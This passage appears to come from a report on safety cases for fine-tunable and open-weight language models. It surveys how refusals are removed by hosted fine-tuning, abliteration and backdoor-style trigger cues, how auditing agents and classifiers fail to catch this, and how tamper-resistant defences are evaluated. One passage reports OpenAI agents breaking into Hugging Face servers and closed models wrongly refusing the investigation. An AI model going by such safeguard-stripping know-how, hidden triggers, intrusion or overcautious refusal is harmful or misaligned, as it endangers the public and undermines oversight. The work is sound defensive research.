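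The invented example shows how much the margin can vary. An attempt that ends u weeks after the jailbreak has had, on average, 10 × (1 − e^(−u/10)) weeks of unhindered work. Each of those weeks adds 0.01 to the chance of success instead of 0.002. Across 10 attempts a year, this gives:

uplift after u weeks = 0.1D + 0.8D × (1 − e^(−u/10))

The uplift reaches 0.3D after about 2.9 weeks, so responding once a month would be too slow for a developer with these numbers. Hosted fine-tuning leaves even less time if the uplift starts closer to the threshold. If the provider raises the time needed to evade safeguards on tuned versions to 0.2 week per request, the uplift falls to 0.23D, which is acceptable. A universal jailbreak would then push it past 0.3D in about a week, so the provider could still respond, but only within that time.

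Once the weights are public, the developer cannot respond this way, because no fix or restriction reaches existing copies. It would also have less warning, since developers generally cannot monitor open-weight models centrally, as Casper and colleagues point out. In the invented example, the uplift would pass 0.3D, reach about 0.84D after six months, and level off near 0.9D. It could also start rising soon after release, because misusers would only need a copy without refusals and would not have to wait for someone to find a jailbreak.

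*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accounts for this in its model of how open release affects welfare. Besides the yearly harm from misuse, the model includes a one-time loss from release because nobody can recall the copies. The uplift model has no such term, so a developer that compares only the yearly figures will miss the difference between a month of high risk and a permanent increase.

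### What the estimate leaves out

Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think it is generally more useful than no model, but advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. The worked example simplifies the model further, so its figures show only how the form of the evasion cost affects the result.

The uplift model's largest omission here is ability added by fine-tuning. Under Equation 4, a misuser can never do better than with the pre-mitigation assistant, so the uplift in the example cannot exceed 0.9D. To account for added ability, a developer would need to replace p_pre with a new success curve. If fine-tuning raised the weekly gain in the example from 0.01 to 0.012, the uplift from public weights would be about 1.09D.

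The uplift model also keeps the number of attempts and the damage per success fixed. If publishing the weights doubled the attempts in the worked example from 10 to 20 a year, the uplift would rise from 0.89D to about 1.88D. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios in which both attempts and damage can vary. AI raised the estimated total risk in seven of them, through more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage, none of which dominated. The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

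Other simplifications may exaggerate the risk. The example assumes that everyone who wants to misuse public weights removes the refusals or finds a copy without them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries will do this, but that the default safeguards can still deter some opportunistic users. If many novices are among those deterred, the uplift from public weights will be lower than 0.89D.

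*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, multiplying expected harm by a factor for each form of access. The factor is 1 for a public API, 0.45 to 0.60 for an API with safety filters, depending on the attacker's skill, and 2 for open weights. For an AI model as capable at cyberattack as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, this gives additional harm of about $39 billion a year with the filtered API and $136 billion with open weights, a roughly 3.5-fold increase, compared with almost ninefold in the invented example. But Anterola and colleagues describe the multipliers as their own uncited assumptions, and they do not include one for hosted fine-tuning. Even with the filtered API, the estimated harm far exceeds the $1 billion a year they use as a reference, so releasing the weights would worsen a risk that was already too high.

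Expert forecasts provide another check, but they estimate the risk across society rather than from a single release. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the estimate fell back close to 0.3% if frontier models had closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and if companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. That estimate combines all these measures, so it does not show how much of the reduction would be lost if developers published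 the weights.

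## Do safeguards hold when the provider hosts the fine-tuning?

The worked example assumed that a customer's training would cut the time to evade safeguards from 0.4 to 0.1 weeks per request. Fine-tuning experiments usually measure a simpler quantity, the share of harmful requests a model answers before and after training. This indicates how much of the refusal training is left, but it doesn't include the delay caused by classifiers and bans, so a developer can't use it directly in the uplift model.

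### What the provider still controls

A provider that hosts fine-tuning keeps several controls, and each could support a different claim in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

| Control | Claim it could support | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Who may fine-tune | A ban costs a misuser a lot of time (C2.2.2) | How long a banned or unknown customer needs to get another account that can order training |
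| Screening of training data | Nobody can easily train the model to behave differently from the tested one (C2.2.1.5) | How much harmful data the screening misses |
| Test of each tuned model | This version's refusals are no weaker than those the red team faced (C2.2.1.3) | How often a weakened model passes |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | The safeguards outside the weights stay in place (C3) | That they run on every tuned version, and how long they take to evade there |
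| Withdrawal | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month (C2.1) | That it can find and disable every affected version in time |

A safety case needs separate evidence for deliberate and accidental loss of refusals. A misuser chooses training data to get past the provider's checks, so the evidence has to come from testers who try to do the same. For accidental loss, the provider can test a sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs to learn how often they weaken refusals. Some controls help with only one of the two problems. Identity checks may keep out a misuser, but they don't stop a hospital from weakening a model's refusals by accident. Screening the training data doesn't stop this either, because the hospital's data contains nothing harmful.

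### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied both kinds of loss soon after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned that model through OpenAI's service and, for comparison, fine-tuned Meta's small open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

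| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the model different standing instructions with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 10 harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and, as far as the researchers know, triggered none of OpenAI's checks.

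The Alpaca and Dolly results make a safety case harder to write because nobody in those tests was trying to remove the model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to be harmless. Refusals weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other categories, so an average over all categories can hide a large loss in one of them.

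Refusals also generally weakened more when the researchers trained on Alpaca with larger adjustments at each step or with smaller batches of examples. This gives hosted fine-tuning a slight safety advantage, because the provider can control the training settings. OpenAI's service at the time let customers choose only the number of passes over the data.

Qi and colleagues also tried two defences, one of which was to screen the training data. They ran the 100 harmful examples through existing tools. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers, while GPT-4, given the usage policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 examples the highest harm score. A provider could therefore screen much better than the moderation tool did, at least for openly harmful data, though a determined customer can still evade screening.

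The other defence was to add examples of the model refusing harmful requests to the fine-tuning data. Adding 100 of these to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding 500 cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but adding 1,000 cut it only to 22.1%. In every case the model remained less safe than before the fine-tuning.

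### Accidental loss in newer models

Researchers still find accidental loss of safety behaviour in newer models, though most of their measurements come from small open-weight ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened safety substantially in both models, although less than training on harmful data did. The paper's proposed method, which tries to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals during training, kept much more of the safety behaviour and still gave competitive maths results.

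How far safeguards erode also depends on training details that a customer may never see. Standard fine-tuning gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answers equal weight. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, found that changing the weight given to different parts of an answer changed how far the safety guardrails eroded, even when accuracy on the task stayed the same. A provider that changes its training method to improve results may therefore also change the safety of customers' models, so it would have to repeat its tests.

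Accidental loss can also be small. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless examples of film-review classification. A safety classifier then judged 1.6% of the model's answers to harmful requests unsafe. *RefusalGuard* used different training data and tests, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a provider cannot apply the loss rate from one published experiment to its own customers.

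These studies also do not directly measure the harm in the example safety case. A retrained model that gives a rude or illegal answer no longer refuses some requests, but it may still refuse the ones that matter for a biological weapon, or answer them badly. The developer would need to measure the accidental loss of refusals with the requests in its own test set.

### Deliberate removal in newer models

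Safeguards could still be deliberately removed through OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2025. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used the service to make eight harmful models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, following other researchers' published methods. They confirmed that all eight gave harmful answers and that the existing defences had not stopped them.

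They then tested whether an AI agent could catch such models before deployment. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, and adapt that test to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of the eight harmful models and each of five models trained for harmless purposes.

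| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught when 1% of harmless jobs are flagged |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models only | 1.4% |
| The standard test only | 19.4% |
| The training data only | 23.1% |
| All the tools | 56.2% |

The standard test did badly because several of the harmful models refused ordinary harmful requests and complied only under conditions their makers had trained into them. Qi and colleagues built such a model in 2023. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of the plain test requests, but to 63.3% when its makers used the cue they had trained it to respond to. A provider that tests only with a fixed list of requests can therefore approve a model that will comply with harmful requests from the person who fine-tuned it.

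Catching 56.2% of harmful jobs is a large improvement on 19.4%, but a safety case would need much more. If a provider received 100,000 training jobs, 100 of them malicious, the auditor would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 999 of the honest ones. Staff would have to review more than a thousand flagged jobs, and about 44 malicious models would still be deployed. A misuser can also try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of detection, three attempts would get at least one model through about 82% of the time (1 − 0.562³). This is why screening before deployment depends on account bans and identity checks.

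The average also combines types of harmful job that the auditor caught at very different rates. It caught every type at least some of the time, but a well-informed misuser would choose one that it caught less often. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. Some of those alarms were partly justified. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful. Egler and colleagues say that this kind of subtle, unintended loss of refusals remains hard to judge.

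They left monitoring of the deployed model to later work, so their result covers only one of the service's layers of defence. Classifiers might block many of the harmful answers that the 44 missed models would give.

A provider can also repair a fine-tuned model instead of rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the film-review data and measured the share of unsafe answers with and without their repair.

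| Share of harmful examples | Unsafe answers, no defence | Unsafe answers, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 18.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20.9% | 0.2% |

To make the repair, the provider first trains a small add-on for two of the model's layers, using 100 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The system then compares the model's internal response to each incoming request with stored responses to harmful and harmless requests, and turns on the add-on only if the request looks harmful. Accuracy on film reviews stayed at about 92%. Six earlier defences left between 1.5% and 5.2% of answers unsafe on average, and several made the model noticeably worse at the task. One cut accuracy to 74%, which a paying customer would be unlikely to accept.

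These results are much better than those of the 2023 defence, but they come from open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the models a safety case would cover. The repair also depends on recognising harmful requests, so a developer would have to test it against people who know this and train the model to get around it. The effect of harmful data also varied widely between models, so each new base model would need its own tests. When 10% of the training examples were harmful and no defence was used, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 3.2% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to 49.4% for Mistral-v0.2.

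The 11.4% for Llama 3.1 and the 80.0% for Llama 2 in 2023 don't show that newer models resist fine-tuning better. Both studies used 100 harmful examples, but Zhang and colleagues mixed theirs with 900 harmless ones and used a different training method, different requests and a different judge.

### What providers offer and check

OpenAI is closing the service that both Qi and Egler used. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can fine-tune models until 6 January 2027. The closure limits misuse because a novice can no longer open an account and start training, though OpenAI does not present it as a safety measure. Existing tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

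OpenAI never included most of its newer models in this offer. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* listed only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for training on example answers, although the company was already directing API customers to much newer models. This limits which fine-tuned models a safety case has to cover. If GPT-4.1 is too weak to help with large-scale harm even after the most dangerous fine-tuning, OpenAI could use an inability argument for its fine-tuned versions and keep its safeguard argument for the newer models.

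After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Scoring the categories separately addresses the uneven losses that Qi and colleagues found. But the categories cover subjects such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and none is specifically for biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The "illicit" category, for advice on committing illicit acts, may cover some of this. Passing the tests is therefore evidence that a model is safe from ordinary harmful content, but weak evidence about the pathway in the example safety case.

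The guide omits several other details that a reviewer would want. OpenAI does not give the pass thresholds or the number of test requests, and does not mention screening of training data, which it had introduced by 2023. It also does not say whether its classifiers run on the answers of tuned models. OpenAI saves usable versions of a model from the last three passes over the data, but does not say whether it tests each of them or only the final one.

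The results of these safety tests may not be stable. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reported that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety test, although an earlier version trained with the same data and settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this. This is only one user's account, but a developer that cites such tests in a safety case should record which version of the test each model passed.

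Microsoft runs its own fine-tuning service for OpenAI's models and has announced that customers can train all the GPT-4.1 models from more than 25 regions. A customer needs an Azure subscription, a project and an assigned access role. OpenAI's decision to stop taking new fine-tuning customers therefore does not by itself prevent new customers from fine-tuning GPT-4.1, and a safety case for the model would have to cover both services.

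A 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes checks before and after training. Microsoft screens the customer's data and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft does not publish them there. Both checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, but not weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft stores only whether each model was deployable. This protects customers' privacy, but the record would not show how close the passing models came to the limit, which a safety case could use.

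Google also offers fine-tuning, reportedly for fairly recent models. According to the news site StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), Google's documentation in June listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older 2.5 series. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation after training, but it is optional and available only as a preview in one region. Because customers can skip this evaluation, a safety case covering all their models would need to rely on checks that Google applies to every job.

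Existing policies cover withdrawal less clearly than any other control. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, longer than the one month in the example safety case. It reserves the right to act faster when safety requires it. To support the one-month claim, OpenAI would have to show that it can use this exception in practice, and that it can disable one customer's fine-tuned model without retiring the base model that everyone else depends on.

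### A claim about every model customers could produce

A safety case for hosted fine-tuning has to cover every model customers could produce, so a safety test of one tuned model isn't enough. The case would have to show roughly that no customer, through any series of training jobs the service accepts, can obtain a model that raises the uplift above T while the provider's other safeguards are running.

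Customers can create a practically unlimited number of fine-tuned versions. OpenAI accepts training sets with as few as 10 examples and lets customers fine-tune a model they have already tuned, so a model that passes its test can be changed again. The developer can't test every possible version, so it needs an argument that covers them all together.

Sampling can provide much of the evidence about accidental loss of safeguards. If a provider tests 300 randomly chosen models from honest customers and none has lost important refusals, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such models have (1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01). Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the size of the service, since 10,000 tuned models could include about 100 weakened ones. A misuser might find one of these if a company had built it into a public product, so the provider would also need to estimate how many are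 accessible to outsiders. The result holds only while customers, base models and training methods stay much the same, and only for losses that the test can detect.

A random sample of past fine-tuning jobs provides little evidence about deliberate removal of refusals, because a misuser will look for the training data that works best and the sample may not contain anything like it. The safest approach is to assume that the misuser succeeds and argue that the service remains safe even if a customer's version refuses nothing. The developer would rerun the red-team exercise, giving the team the same fine-tuning access as customers and keeping the live classifiers and bans in force, and use the shortest evasion time per request that the team achieves. In the invented example from the last section, that time would have to be at least 0.15 week.

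This argument no longer depends on refusals, so it holds for every version of the model, whether or not that version still refuses. It doesn't cover any ability that fine-tuning adds. To cover that, the developer would have to run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it trains the model to be as dangerous as possible within the limits of the service, and enter the resulting success rates in the uplift model.

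If the classifiers and bans are not enough alone, the developer can also include screening, tests before deployment or repairs in its safety argument. It would then have to measure how often each one fails against the method that defeats it most easily, and whether they tend to fail together. Two checks that each miss 40% of harmful jobs would together miss 16% if their failures were independent, but 40% if they missed the same jobs.

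The developer can also narrow the safety case by limiting fine-tuning to certain base models, vetted customers, particular training methods or a maximum amount of data, or by ruling out further training of tuned models. Each limit reduces the range of model versions the argument has to cover, provided the service enforces it.

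## Do safeguards hold once outsiders have the weights?

A provider that hosts fine-tuning can restrict who trains a model, what data they use and which base model they start from. It loses these controls when outsiders get the weights, and only the safeguards inside the weights remain. A safety argument then depends on how hard those safeguards are to remove, and on whether a developer can build the model to make removal harder.

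### What removal costs

Meta's Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when it came out in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained its chat version to stop refusing harmful requests (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*). They used a single graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%), and the retrained one refused 5 (0.6%). Its scores on two standard tests of general ability rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 and from 0.82 to 0.83, so a misuser could have removed the refusals without reducing the model's general ability as measured by these tests.

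These figures measure how often the model refused to answer. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for common phrases and by having a person read the answers. They did not test whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm, and they thought the models of the time posed limited risks.

Removal has since become easier. A newer method, called abliteration, cancels the internal pattern that makes a model refuse, and free software automates it. In May 2026, Financial Times reporters used one such tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times. The altered model answered questions that the original refused. The reporters removed these safeguards themselves, though the newspaper also tested altered models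 with Alice, a company that sells AI security services and so has an interest in such findings. Google told the reporters that the technique was a known problem for all open models.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, ran a larger comparison, putting hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that open-weight and closed models did about equally well, but that every abliterated model (one whose refusal training had been removed) failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards.

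Extra safeguards around the model do not change this. When the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen, who reported this, noted that critics object that such safeguards are harder to enforce once others can download and alter a model. A month later, Gizmodo reported that a start-up was selling a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards.

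GLM-5.3 is also more capable than the models in the earlier tests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it wrote working attacks on known web-browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers removed its restrictions. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat of both tests would be useful.

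In the invented example from the section on estimated risk, each misuser took 0.1 week to remove the refusals from public weights. If removal takes ten minutes instead, or about 0.001 week, the uplift is e^(−0.0001) × D − 0.1D. This is about 0.9D, the same as with no safeguards.

### How many altered models are in circulation

Most published counts cover Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They measure different things, and one comes from someone with a stake in the result. The table also draws on *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News.

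| Figure | What it counts | Date | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3,500 models, downloaded 13 million times | Models altered with one tool | May 2026 | The tool's author, speaking to the Financial Times |
| About 600, rising to more than 6,000 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | 2024 and May 2026 | NPR, on WXXI News |
| More than 6,500 | Models on Hugging Face with tags that indicate removed safeguards | July 2026 | Stokel-Walker |
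| More than 29,000 | Pages on Hugging Face that advertise models as uncensored or without safeguards | Late September 2026 | Tech Against Terrorism, on CBS News |

The first figure is the tool author's own claim, and the newspaper reported it as such. It may be right, but a safety case should not treat it as a measurement. The 13 million downloads may also have come from fewer than 13 million users, because one person can download many models or the same one repeatedly.

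Outsiders can check the other counts, though these rely on how uploaders describe their models. The labels do not show how thoroughly the safeguards were removed. For example, one uploader says an altered version of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The difference between 6,500 and 29,000 is poor evidence of growth because the larger figure uses a broader definition. The tenfold increase in NPR's comparison is better evidence because NPR counted the same kind of model at both dates.

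Altered versions also appear quickly. Tech Against Terrorism found them online within three days of a popular model's release, and in one case within a day. The tool's author claims to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes. The example safety case gives the developer a month to correct a dangerous deployment, but by then anyone looking for an altered copy could have had one for weeks.

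There is much less evidence about what people do with these models. NPR found anecdotes, including a claim in an extremist chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research explosives. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups used the models it studied. Low observed use is weak reassurance because people run these models on their own computers, where developers cannot see the requests. Tech Against Terrorism also cautions that its benchmark tests whether a model provides what a user asks for, not whether the user could act on it.

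Some uses of "abliterated" models, whose refusals have been removed, are legitimate. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", and that refusals can get in the way of useful work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, advanced closed models refused to help investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. This is a reason to value models that refuse less, but it doesn't help a developer whose safety case depends on refusals.

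### Why a release cannot be undone

A downloaded model can run offline, so its developer can't switch it off and usually doesn't know who has a copy.

Taking files down stops only new downloads, and websites do it inconsistently. Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other altered models a month later, including another version of GLM-5.3. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed only one. The developer of the refusal-removal tool has told NPR that he is working to keep it available if websites start taking altered models down.

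Takedowns may still reduce casual misuse. Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, distinguishes criminals who remove safeguards themselves from a website that distributes altered models to everyone. A developer that relied on this distinction would need figures to support it.

Developers may be able to trace copies of their models that they cannot take back. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks built into the weights, and statistical tests that indicate whether one model descends from another. AISI compares these methods to fingerprinting, which a careful person can evade but which still helps investigators. The methods could help a developer judge how far altered versions have spread and update its estimate of harm, though they wouldn't directly reduce that harm.

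A developer could instead hand over only part of the model. In split deployment, as Casper and colleagues call it, some of the model's layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. The developer can then end access by switching off its part. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. This is easy when the withheld portion is small, and researchers do not yet know how much harder it becomes as the developer withholds more. A developer could also distribute the model in encrypted form, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of those discussed here.

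### Theft and leaks

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to a thief or to an employee who leaks the files. The safeguard argument then fails for the stolen or leaked copy, as it does after a public release.

Someone who steals a model's weights may keep them private, so that far fewer people can misuse them than after a public release. But a developer chooses when to release weights and can test the model first, whereas it may not notice a theft. If it doesn't, it could keep citing a safeguard argument that no longer covers every copy.

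A safeguard argument for a model behind an API needs evidence that the weights are secure, which red-teaming with prompts does not provide. The developer would have to show who can access the weights, how it would detect copying, and what it would do if someone copied them. It should also estimate the risk if the weights leak.

Giving weights to selected parties adds places from which they can leak. Suppose, hypothetically, that there are 20 recipients, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of losing a copy. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, in the first year and about 87% over five years. Real recipients may share software or contractors, so their risks are not independent. But a developer that vets each recipient separately may still underestimate the risk from the group.

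Safeguards that survive tampering would help in all these cases, including with stolen weights.

### Building resistance into the weights

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by the number of training steps it takes to restore the harmful behaviour. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights slightly.

A developer can simulate an attacker's tampering during training and teach the model to keep its safeguards despite it. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. An earlier version of the paper described TAR as the first method robust to the red-teaming they considered.

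In **unlearning**, the developer tries to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model while leaving its other knowledge intact. One version, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material without changing how it processes harmless material.

Unlearning can make a model look safe without making the knowledge hard to restore. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why. Let S be a score for the forbidden ability. If an attacker takes one small training step, the score changes by approximately

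ΔS ≈ −η ⟨∇S, g⟩

where η is the size of the step, ∇S is the direction in weight space that raises the score fastest, and g is the gradient of the attacker's training loss. Training moves the weights against g, so the score rises when that movement lines up with ∇S. Unlearning lowers S on the day of release but places no limit on ΔS. Two models can therefore have the same low score and recover at very different speeds.

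Li and colleagues tested this on a small model with facts that it had never learned. After two different unlearning methods, its scores for reproducing those facts were 0.112 and 0.032. After the same further training, the scores rose to 0.326 and 0.257, so the gap between the second score and the first shrank from more than 70% to about 20%.

**Filtering the pretraining data.** Pretraining is the first and longest stage, when a model learns most of what it knows. If the developer removes dangerous material from the data beforehand, an attacker has to teach the model the subject instead of reviving knowledge it already has.

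O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. The stricter version of their filter discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. The other version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

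The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this. None of the defences held when the testers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

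The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering would work in a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues measured danger with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to the dangerous material, and stopped training their unfiltered model when it got half of them right. Larger models learn more from fewer examples, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether these models would need more extensive filtering.

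Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can prevent a model from learning a whole scientific field, but has not produced durable safeguards against simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or in narrower scientific topics. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The details of the filter also matter, since the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective when Wallace and colleagues tested it.

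### What the defences withstood

| Approach | Reported by its developers | Independent findings or known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training against simulated tampering (TAR) | Hundreds of steps | Struggled against other fine-tuning attacks and damaged the model's fluency |
| Unlearning and related methods | Often thousands of examples, sometimes tens of thousands | Several hundred steps at best, often only dozens |
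| Filtering pretraining data | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Failed when testers combined fine-tuning with supplied information |

The independent figures for unlearning come from Casper and colleagues, who compared the results in defence papers with tests by other researchers. AISI is more pessimistic about defences added by fine-tuning, and says anyone can undo them in minutes with dozens of examples. The two assessments are compatible if AISI is describing typical methods and Casper and colleagues the best ones. Both rate the defences as much less robust than the original papers did.

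Steps are an imperfect unit, because a step in one study may involve far more text than a step in another. In the filtering experiment, each step averaged about 30,000 tokens. An attack with many steps also isn't necessarily slow or expensive. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a greater obstacle, but nobody has established how much it would slow an attacker.

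### Why the original tests were misleading

Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 study of hosted fine-tuning, later examined why defences performed so much worse when other researchers tested them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used several published defences as case studies. They concluded that even evaluating such a defence is extremely difficult, and that the results can easily make it look more durable than it is.

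Defences are hard to test partly because researchers must fix settings that an attacker can vary, such as the data, the size of each adjustment, the number of steps and the type of training. Casper and colleagues cite Qi's study as evidence that results are sensitive to these settings, and that a defence can hold against one form of tampering but fail against another. A developer that has tuned its defence against one attack may therefore know little about how well it would work against a slightly different one.

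Suppose a defence holds against 19 out of 20 variations of an attack. A researcher who tests one at random has a 95% chance of reporting that the defence works, but an attacker who can try all 20 for $10 each is certain to succeed for at most $200. The worst result therefore matters much more to a safety case than the average, and the developer has to look for it deliberately.

A safeguard can also seem to work because it has damaged the model. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR partly because Qi's study and another had found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. A model that writes nonsense will do badly on questions about weapons, but it will do badly on everything else too, so no developer would want to release it. Li and colleagues apply a similar check to attacks, counting one as successful only if the resulting model exceeds a limit on the forbidden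 ability and remains useful for ordinary tasks.

Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers studying durable safeguards make narrower claims, about attackers they have clearly defined and thoroughly tested against. Qi and colleagues do not reject the research itself.

### Results from 2026

Later work tests safeguards against a wider range of attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) includes several kinds of fine-tuning, as well as attacks that interfere directly with a model's internal representations. It criticises evaluations that cover only the original model, because they can overstate how resilient its safeguards are. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that even resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources, and without changing the weights. A developer could therefore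 show that a safeguard is hard to remove by fine-tuning while showing little about how well it resists these easier attacks.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that recent defences remain easy to defeat.

Gradient sealing, which Li and colleagues proposed in September 2026, is one of the newest defences. It tries to fix the weakness in the equation above by limiting ΔS as well as S. The developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material and records which internal units become more active. The developer then pushes those units in the original model into a range where further training has little effect on them.

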